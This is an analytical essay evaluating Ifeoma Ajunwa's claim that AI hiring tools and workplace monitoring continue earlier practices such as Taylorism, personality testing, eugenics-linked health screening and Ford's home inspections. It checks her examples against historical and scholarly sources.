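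Ajunwa cites the best-known early review of whether the tests predicted job performance, which Robert Guion and Richard Gottier published in *Personnel Psychology* in 1965. They reviewed twelve years of studies from two leading journals and found no general evidence that personality measures were good or practical tools for choosing employees. Some tests had predicted performance in some jobs, but the results were too inconsistent for an employer to assume that a standard test would work in a new setting. Employers had by then been buying such tests for about forty years, but that doesn't prove they wanted them for control. They may have believed the sales literature, and Lussier stresses how aggressively Humm and Wadsworth marketed theirs.

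### Eugenics, life insurance and wellness programmes

Ajunwa traces the measurement of workers' health to eugenics, the movement to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. She told Reimagining the Internet that workplace wellness programmes "came out of the eugenics movement", and that life insurance did too. Her main example, which she says is also in the book, is a meeting at the insurer MetLife about offering life insurance to workers. As she tells it, those present saw the policies as a Trojan horse. Workers would have to take medical tests to get the insurance, and the employer could then dismiss those found unfit.

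Ajunwa's claim about life insurance is wrong as she put it. The National Library of Medicine's *Collecting and Applying Data to Reduce Risks* dates life insurance to England in the mid-1700s, more than a century before Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. American and British insurers were already screening applicants with medical examinations in the 1860s. Ajunwa may have meant only the policies that employers bought for their workforces, since the meeting was about those. In the interview she gave no date for the meeting and named nobody who was there, so the story rests on her account.

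The Life Extension Institute gives her stronger evidence. She cites a *New York Times* report on its launch in December 1913. The Yale economist Irving Fisher was one of its founders. Vassar College's *April 6, 1917* (1917), a chronicle entry about a lecture he gave there, calls him an early eugenicist. The Institute's president had come from another insurer, Equitable. The Institute promoted regular medical examinations for people who felt well, much as wellness programmes do now. So a eugenicist and an insurance man did work together on health screening in the year Ford set up his Sociological Department.

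Even so, insurers had their own reason for this work, which was to reduce death claims. By 1911 they had calculated how much a person's occupation, weight, family history and personal habits added to the risk of death. MetLife also tried to improve people's health, which it would have had little reason to do if it only wanted to weed out the unfit. It started a visiting nurse service in 1909 and gave out more than 500 million health pamphlets between 1912 and 1929. It also helped pay for a campaign in Framingham, Massachusetts, where yearly deaths from tuberculosis fell from an average of 1.2 per thousand people in 1907–16 to 0.4 in 1923.

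Insurers used race in choosing whom to insure, and their statisticians compared death rates by nationality. But some results contradicted eugenic expectations. In one set of studies, researchers expected high death rates among Italian, Russian and Austro-Hungarian immigrants but found that these groups had the lowest. The researchers attributed many of the differences to culture and recommended health education.

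Employers also had a financial motive to screen workers. Under the workmen's compensation system of the early twentieth century, they had to pay for injuries at work. They could reduce that cost by making the work safer or by not hiring people who seemed likely to be hurt. Ajunwa's bibliography includes an article by Nate Holdren on this system, and its title, *Incentivizing Safety and Discrimination*, refers to both effects.

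The history after the 1920s also counts against the claim that wellness programmes descend from eugenics. Nopper and Zelickson (2023), in *Wellness Capitalism*, write that employee assistance and wellness programmes surged over the past half-century, long after the Institute's founding. Ajunwa herself gives a more direct cause in the same interview when she says that American employers want healthy workers because they pay for health insurance. *Toward a Critical Theory of Corporate Wellness* casts doubt on that motive. It documents that the programmes fail to return what they cost, and concludes that they give employers more control over workers. However, it traces them to recent ideas about personal responsibility and "human capital", not to eugenics. The ideal of the perfectly fit worker may well connect the two periods, as Ajunwa says, but insurance is better documented as an origin of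 the programmes themselves.

### The European Science of Work

*Taylorism, the European Science of Work, and the Quantified Self at Work* challenges a different part of the line Ajunwa draws from Taylor. It likens workplace sensors more to European physiology than to Taylor's stopwatch. The historian Anson Rabinbach gave the European school its name.

While Taylor's observers timed workers' movements, European physiologists studied how those movements strained the body. In the late nineteenth century, the Italian Angelo Mosso built the ergograph, a device that recorded how a finger weakened as it repeatedly lifted a weight. Under this approach, an employer should fit the work to the body's rhythms and not just look for the fastest motion. The article calls the resulting match between the worker's rhythms and those of production "isorhythmia". It calls the outcome "soft domination" because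 workers who feel less strain are less likely to rebel.

Unlike the stopwatch, the comparison accounts for devices that measure the state of the body, such as those that record sleep or heart rate. Nobody at Bethlehem Steel took such measurements. Ajunwa's phrase "iteration of scientific management" fits a tracker that counts parcels better than one that measures heart rate.

But the American and European traditions were never fully separate. Taylor had consulted European research on fatigue, and Europeans were modifying his methods. Münsterberg, whose 1913 proposal started the American interest in industrial tests, also helped to define "psychotechnics", the German applied psychology of work. According to *Reality Made Calibratable*, German psychologists were testing the aptitude of military drivers during the First World War, and the American army began intelligence testing in 1917. Ajunwa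 could include the European work and still claim continuity, but she would need to trace the history to more than one origin. The comparison with European physiology shows a similarity but doesn't show that one tradition developed from the other.

### Unions and the law after 1935

Ajunwa treats unions as the main restraint on employers. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935, known as the Wagner Act, gave most private-sector workers a protected right to organise and bargain collectively. A union with a contract could challenge a time standard or a dismissal, which a single worker could rarely do. Ford resisted unions until 1941.

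The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 weakened the unions' position. It banned the closed shop, in which an employer hires only union members, and let states forbid contracts that required workers to join. Some employers took the Act as permission to go much further. In testimony to a House subcommittee, reproduced on the teaching site History Matters, a union official said that company officials at a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, had led a mob attack on organisers. The union's lawyer argued that the Act gave employers "apparent immunity" unless someone could prove that they were directly involved. Both men were speaking for the union, but their testimony shows how little protection the 1935 law could give workers in a town without one.

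Unions were still powerful after 1947. According to Phillips-Fein's *Business Conservatism on the Shop Floor* (2010), there was an average of 352 major strikes a year in the 1950s, a record for the century. The decline came later and took decades, with union membership falling from about a third of American employees in the mid-1950s to about a fifth by 1983.

Unions did not oppose every attempt to study workers, and they could bargain over the terms. In 1945 the car workers' leader Walter Reuther said that "human engineering" was as important as mechanical engineering, and Loizides and Sonnad report that he worked with Henry Ford II to revive Ford's efforts in that field.

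This made the protection fragile, because the Wagner Act put no general limit on what an employer could measure. It stopped managers from asking about union sympathies, and some then turned to questions about movie heroes and traffic policemen. As union membership fell, fewer workers had anyone to object on their behalf.

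## AI hiring and management since 2000, and whether they break with the past

Ford's investigators and the early personality testers produced records that a manager still had to read. From the 1990s, software companies sold employers systems that could score applicants or workers without a manager. Ajunwa links each of the main tools to an older practice.

| Present tool | Older counterpart | Data that go in | Decision that comes out |
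|---|---|---|---|
| Online personality test, such as Unicru's | Printed personality tests | Answers about moods and habits | Whether a recruiter sees the application |
| Automated video interview | Phrenology | Recorded face, voice and words | A grade for the candidate |
| Productivity app | Taylor's stopwatch | Keystrokes, emails, location, time per task | A ranking, a warning or a dismissal |
| Wearables and wellness apps | Ford's home inspections | Sleep, heart rate, exercise, diet | An insurance discount or a label for the worker |

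### Unicru and the "best people"

Unicru, an American software company, sold hiring platforms that used a personality test. *The Paradox of Automation as Anti-Bias Intervention* (Ajunwa, 2020) reports that its manuals encouraged employers to identify their high-selling staff from their own records and "clone your best people". Ajunwa told Reimagining the Internet that hiring systems commonly sort applications into "green", "yellow" and "red". Recruiters see the green applications and may see the yellow ones. Nobody sees the red ones, and the system keeps no record of them, so the employer cannot check later whether most of the rejected applicants were women or members of minorities.

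The manuals come from Ajunwa's research with Daniel Greene. For *Platforms at Work* (2019), they collected 135 texts from company archives, the trade press and newspapers, covering 1990 to 2006, and compared what vendors promised with what the platforms let managers do. Among other things, the platforms put applicants' details into standard fields that were easy to move around a company, and spread the same management techniques from one workplace to the next. Ajunwa and Greene conclude that managers came to see workers as "fungible human capital", available on demand and easy to move between tasks and firms.

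In the podcast, Ajunwa gave the original tagline as "clone your best worker" and said that vendors began selling the platforms as a cure for bias only later. But her 2020 article quotes a July 2001 *Chicago Tribune* report in which AI hiring is already praised as "blind to things like color, age, sexual orientation", so vendors may have made both promises at once. Sales material is evidence of what vendors offered, but it cannot show whom employers then hired.

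Amazon's experience is better evidence of results. Its engineers in Edinburgh built 500 computer models that searched past candidates' résumés for about 50,000 key terms, and used them to recommend new candidates. Within a year they noticed that the system favored men. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's" and filtered out graduates of two women's colleges, probably because most of the résumés it had been trained on were men's. Amazon dropped the system, and Reuters reported this in 2018.

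The closest of Ajunwa's four pairings is between Unicru and the old personality tests. Unicru's test is still a questionnaire about temperament that employers use to screen applicants. Using existing staff as a benchmark is also old, since Humm and Wadsworth had done so with unsatisfactory employees. The larger change is that an applicant can now fail without anyone reading the answers.

### Video interviews and phrenology

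In an automated video interview, the candidate answers timed on-screen questions in front of a camera. Software often grades the recording, though many candidates Ajunwa met while researching the book had assumed a person would watch it.

HireVue is one of the leading vendors. According to the trade publication HR Brew, Ajunwa's paper on the subject describes a HireVue database of around 25,000 pieces of facial and linguistic information, which gave recruiters a measure of how well a candidate might perform. She told Hendrix that the company had claimed to read emotions and trustworthiness from signs such as tightened lips, which is similar to what phrenologists claimed about the skull.

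Ajunwa objects that the science does not support such readings. She cites social psychologists who found no universal way of expressing emotion, and gives the example of a Russian who might find an American's broad smile suspicious. One system also misjudged voices, marking many southerners as lacking confidence because it mistook the way they ended their sentences for questions.

Ajunwa's comparison with phrenology is between two similar errors, so it does not depend on phrenology having influenced HireVue. But it covers less of the industry than it once did. HireVue announced in 2021, after an internal audit, that it had stopped using facial analysis to screen candidates. Software that grades a candidate's words may be inaccurate or biased, but it does not judge character from the shape or movement of the body. Ajunwa answers that HireVue had by then made the combination of AI and video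 "entrenched as standard practice for recruitment", and that no law stops other vendors from analysing faces. How well the comparison holds now depends on how many vendors still analyse faces.

### Productivity apps and the stopwatch

Manokha's *New Means of Workplace Surveillance* describes InterGuard, a typical monitoring product that records an employee's emails, instant messages, keystrokes, web use, location and printing. The employer can rank staff on any of these and receive an alert when someone behaves unusually. In Amazon's warehouses, loaders carry a device that shows the shortest route to a shelf and, if they are behind target, by how much. Ajunwa told Hendrix of Amazon workers who learned by text message that they had missed their quota and lost their jobs.

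The resemblance to time study is strong, especially in how employers set the pace. In a passage of the book that Kumar quotes, Ajunwa writes that managers no longer need to be present, because "finding the fastest worker" and making the others keep up coerces workers without them. Taylor also based his standards on the quickest men he could find. But his assistants were looking for better ways to do the job, and sometimes they found one, such as a lighter shovel for ore. An employer who only counts keystrokes times workers without looking for a better method. Amazon's device is closer to Taylor's time study, since it gives the loader a route as well as a speed.

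Figures on the prevalence of this monitoring are hard to compare. Manokha cites an American Management Association finding that 66 per cent of companies monitor internet use and 45 per cent log keystrokes. Ajunwa (2025), in *AI and Captured Capital*, cites a 2024 Forbes Advisor survey in which 43 per cent of respondents said their employer monitored their online activity. The first source counts companies and the second counts people who know about the monitoring, so comparing them can't show whether monitoring has become more common.

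### Wearables and Ford's inspectors

By 2015 at least 24,500 employees of the oil company BP were wearing Fitbit bracelets as part of a wellness programme. Another firm, Profusion, tracked 31 of its staff around the clock on 171 measures, including sleep and heart rate, and sorted them into groups such as "busy and coping" and "irritated and unsettled". Like Ford's investigators, Profusion classified people by how they lived outside work.

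The money at stake is much smaller than it was at Ford. Manokha reports a survey of 121 American employers in which wellness incentives averaged $693 per employee in 2015. For someone earning $30,000 a year, that is a little over 2 per cent of pay, while Ford's lowest-paid men stood to lose 46 per cent. Manokha thinks workers now fear instead that they will become less attractive to any employer. He cites the researcher André Spicer, who found that one large wellness programme had made previously contented employees anxious about losing their jobs. This is only one programme, but it suggests that a scheme offering a small bonus can still make workers fear for their jobs.

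A bracelet collects data without the home visits that Ford's inspections required, and the worker often uploads the data herself. This makes the practice cheaper and easier to extend to a whole workforce. It also means there is no inspector at the door, who gave Ford's workers something obvious to resent.

### Captured capital

Ajunwa's term "captured capital" refers to the data that employers take from workers, with or without their knowledge, as part of the employment bargain. The data are "captured" because workers who need the job have little choice, and "capital" because the employer can use them to run the business better or automate the work, or sell them to data brokers.

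Ajunwa's best example is from Hollywood, where a background actor had to report to a trailer after a few days of filming. A row of cameras scanned her body while she made scared and surprised faces. Nobody told her whether or how the studio would use the replica. Five background actors told the American broadcaster NPR that they had felt unable to refuse. Employers collected data that these actors had little choice about giving, and the resulting replicas could replace them.

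Ajunwa's other examples fit less well. AI developers trained systems such as Apple's Siri on the emails of staff at Enron, an energy company that collapsed in a fraud scandal. But investigators had collected the emails, and the companies that profited had never employed the people who wrote them. Kenyan workers labelled offensive text for ChatGPT for as little as $1.32 an hour. Producing the labels was their job, so the complaint there is mainly about pay.

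Ajunwa also points to a wristband that Amazon patented in 2018, which senses where a worker's hands are and vibrates to guide them to the right bin. She writes that the motive for such devices is to collect data for training robots, and cites as support that Amazon later introduced humanoid robots in its warehouses. The timing gives her claim some support, but a patent does not show that Amazon used the wristband, let alone that it trained robots on the data.

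Two reports describe the same practice more directly. Ethan Zuckerman, who hosts Reimagining the Internet, recalled that United Auto Workers leaders had told him about ten years earlier that car companies were filming workers' movements and would use the film to train robots. One asked him whether workers had any right to the intellectual property. Tiran Bajgiran, a law student at Harvard, writes that Uber uses data on its drivers' routes and speeds to help train self-driving vehicles.

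Frank Gilbreth was filming workers a century earlier, and Taylor began by recording what the most skilful men did. Both methods gave employers workers' knowledge, which they used to instruct other workers. Captured capital continues that transfer, except that employers may now use the knowledge to train a machine. Taylor's methods also put people out of work, but he still needed men to load the iron.

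Ajunwa (2025) calls this path an "extreme iteration of Taylorism", in which employers give up the shared prosperity that Taylor promised. That part of the contrast is weak, because many employers who adopted Taylor's stopwatch methods had dropped the promise long before AI. The prospect that records of a worker's own work will make her unnecessary is more likely to be new.

Ajunwa gives little evidence that employers have yet used data captured from workers to replace them. She cites a February 2023 survey of 1,000 American business leaders, in which 49 per cent said their companies used ChatGPT, and 48 per cent of those said it had replaced workers. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only about three months earlier. More importantly, ChatGPT had learned mainly from text on the internet, so these job losses, if the answers are accurate, did not depend on data that the employers had captured from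 their own staff.

The idea also changes what Ajunwa thinks is wrong with monitoring. In *Algorithms at Work* (Ajunwa, 2018), she weighed the employer's financial interest in productivity apps against the worker's privacy. Now she asks who should profit from the data, and proposes giving workers a stake in automation, a licence fee or a guaranteed income. A Jotwell review contrasts this with the approach of the law professor Veena Dubal, who would restrict what employers may collect. Ajunwa is still concerned about privacy, which she says she has covered elsewhere, but a payment for data would not restore the privacy that she and her co-authors defended in 2017.

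### A change of degree or of kind?

Manokha, a political economist at Oxford, argues that employers now watch workers in a different way, not merely more than before. A supervisor could watch only a few people at a time, at the workplace, and looked mostly at how they worked. Sensors and software record everyone continuously and can keep recording after hours. A Californian executive sued her employer for firing her after she deleted an app that had tracked her driving speed outside working hours. Employers can also combine these data, until an employee becomes "a score on a manager's dashboard".

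His argument draws on the philosopher Michel Foucault, who held that people who may be watched at any moment begin to police themselves. Workers on a factory floor could see when the supervisor had left, but workers under constant recording have no such moment. Some UPS drivers say they feel intimidated and work faster.

Manokha overstates the contrast with the past when he treats Ford's interest in workers' health and morals as the single exception to a long history of monitoring only performance. Employers who bought temperament tests or sent staff for medical examinations were also assessing more than performance. His case is stronger on continuous recording, which no earlier employer could carry out.

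Even that has not made workers fully visible. Sum, Shi and Fox (2025), in *It's Always a Losing Game*, analysed 200 Reddit posts about monitoring from between 2019 and 2022 and interviewed ten employees and managers. Workers said that monitoring caused stress and made them less productive. Some responded by confusing the software, quitting or "soldiering", the deliberate slow working that Taylor had complained about. Seventy of the posts came from the forum r/antiwork, so we cannot infer from the study how common these experiences are. It does show that some workers can still hold back effort. The machinists at Midvale had agreed on a slow pace together, but Sum and colleagues found mostly individual tactics, which they take as a sign of how little power these workers have.

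Another argument for a break with the past is that software predicts what workers will do, whereas Taylor's observers recorded what they had done. Bajgiran writes that employers can now identify staff who are likely to resign, talk to reporters or organise a union. Hiring tests were always predictions too, but the worker had to sit down and answer questions. Employers can now base predictions on emails and log-ins, and make and revise them without the worker knowing.

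Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020) take a position between continuity and rupture. They build on the economist Richard Edwards, who saw the workplace as a site of conflict over control and divided control into directing, evaluating and disciplining workers. They identify two ways in which employers use algorithms for each purpose:

- To direct workers, employers restrict their options and recommend what to do.
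- To evaluate workers, they record what workers do and rate it.
- To discipline workers, they replace some and reward others.

Taylor's foremen and clerks did most of this by hand. Kellogg and her co-authors nevertheless consider algorithmic control distinct from the machinery and rule books that employers had relied on for the previous century. This is probably the most useful way to read Ajunwa's word "iteration", with employers pursuing the same purposes of control by new means.

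In the 2020 article, Ajunwa answers the charge that there is nothing new here by quoting the legal scholar Jack Balkin. Balkin thinks "What is genuinely new here?" is the wrong question to ask about a technology, since one can always find a precedent. He would ask what the technology makes more important than it was before. This is a good reason for lawmakers not to wait for proof of novelty, though historians still have to say which parts are old.

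### What drives the monitoring

Ajunwa treats technology as one cause of monitoring in her account of the bandwagon effect. She compares a new tool to Chekhov's gun, which must go off once it has appeared on stage. She also points to ideology. She told Reimagining the Internet that employers began to claim a say in life outside work with the rise of neoliberalism, by which she meant a belief in individual liberty that downgraded the state's responsibility for welfare. In the 2025 essay she adds an "AI arms race" between countries, which she thinks encourages governments to let firms develop and use AI unchecked.

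Breznitz, Levy and colleagues, in *Workplace Surveillance*, hypothesise that the main driver of surveillance is the pursuit of profit, together with the balance of power between employers and workers, rather than technology itself. This is the starting point of a research project, not yet a result, but they give reasons to take it seriously. Wearables are now common in mining, where workers are skilled, well paid and hard to replace, and employers there introduced them mainly to protect health and help with rescues. In France, monitoring staff without telling them is a crime, and employers must consult the works council before introducing new surveillance. American employers do not have to tell their staff about monitoring. If technology were the main cause, the same devices should have led to much the same monitoring everywhere.

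Technology helps explain the timing, since constant tracking spread when sensors became cheap. It explains less well who is tracked and for whose benefit. Like Ajunwa, Breznitz and colleagues describe a bandwagon, but they suggest that technology companies help create it by telling employers a persuasive story about the future.

Ajunwa has moved closer to this view. She stressed control in the book's introduction, but in the 2025 essay she writes that firms quantify workers "with profit as the principal goal", and she wants the law to correct an imbalance of power. The change makes her account of the present more convincing, since selling data and automating jobs are ways to make money. It also weakens the idea that employers in every period wanted control for its own sake.

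Kumar finds a different kind of continuity in the book, in who faces discrimination, and considers Ajunwa's treatment of race a major contribution. In Kumar's reading, Ajunwa shows that personality tests and other new technologies, combined with old prejudices, have kept past discrimination going with few changes. This could be true even if today's tools did not descend from older ones. Amazon's résumé models, which learned from past résumés that came mostly from men, show how new tools could continue sex discrimination.

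Ajunwa expects democratic reform to give workers some control over their data, but Kumar is less optimistic. Kumar cites research by David Lyon, Karen Levy and others showing that states and companies invade people's privacy in the name of security and prosperity, and doubts that they have the political will to stop. If bargaining power drives monitoring, that doubt is hard to dismiss, because the actors who objected to body scans had a union that could call a strike, and most American workers have no such union.
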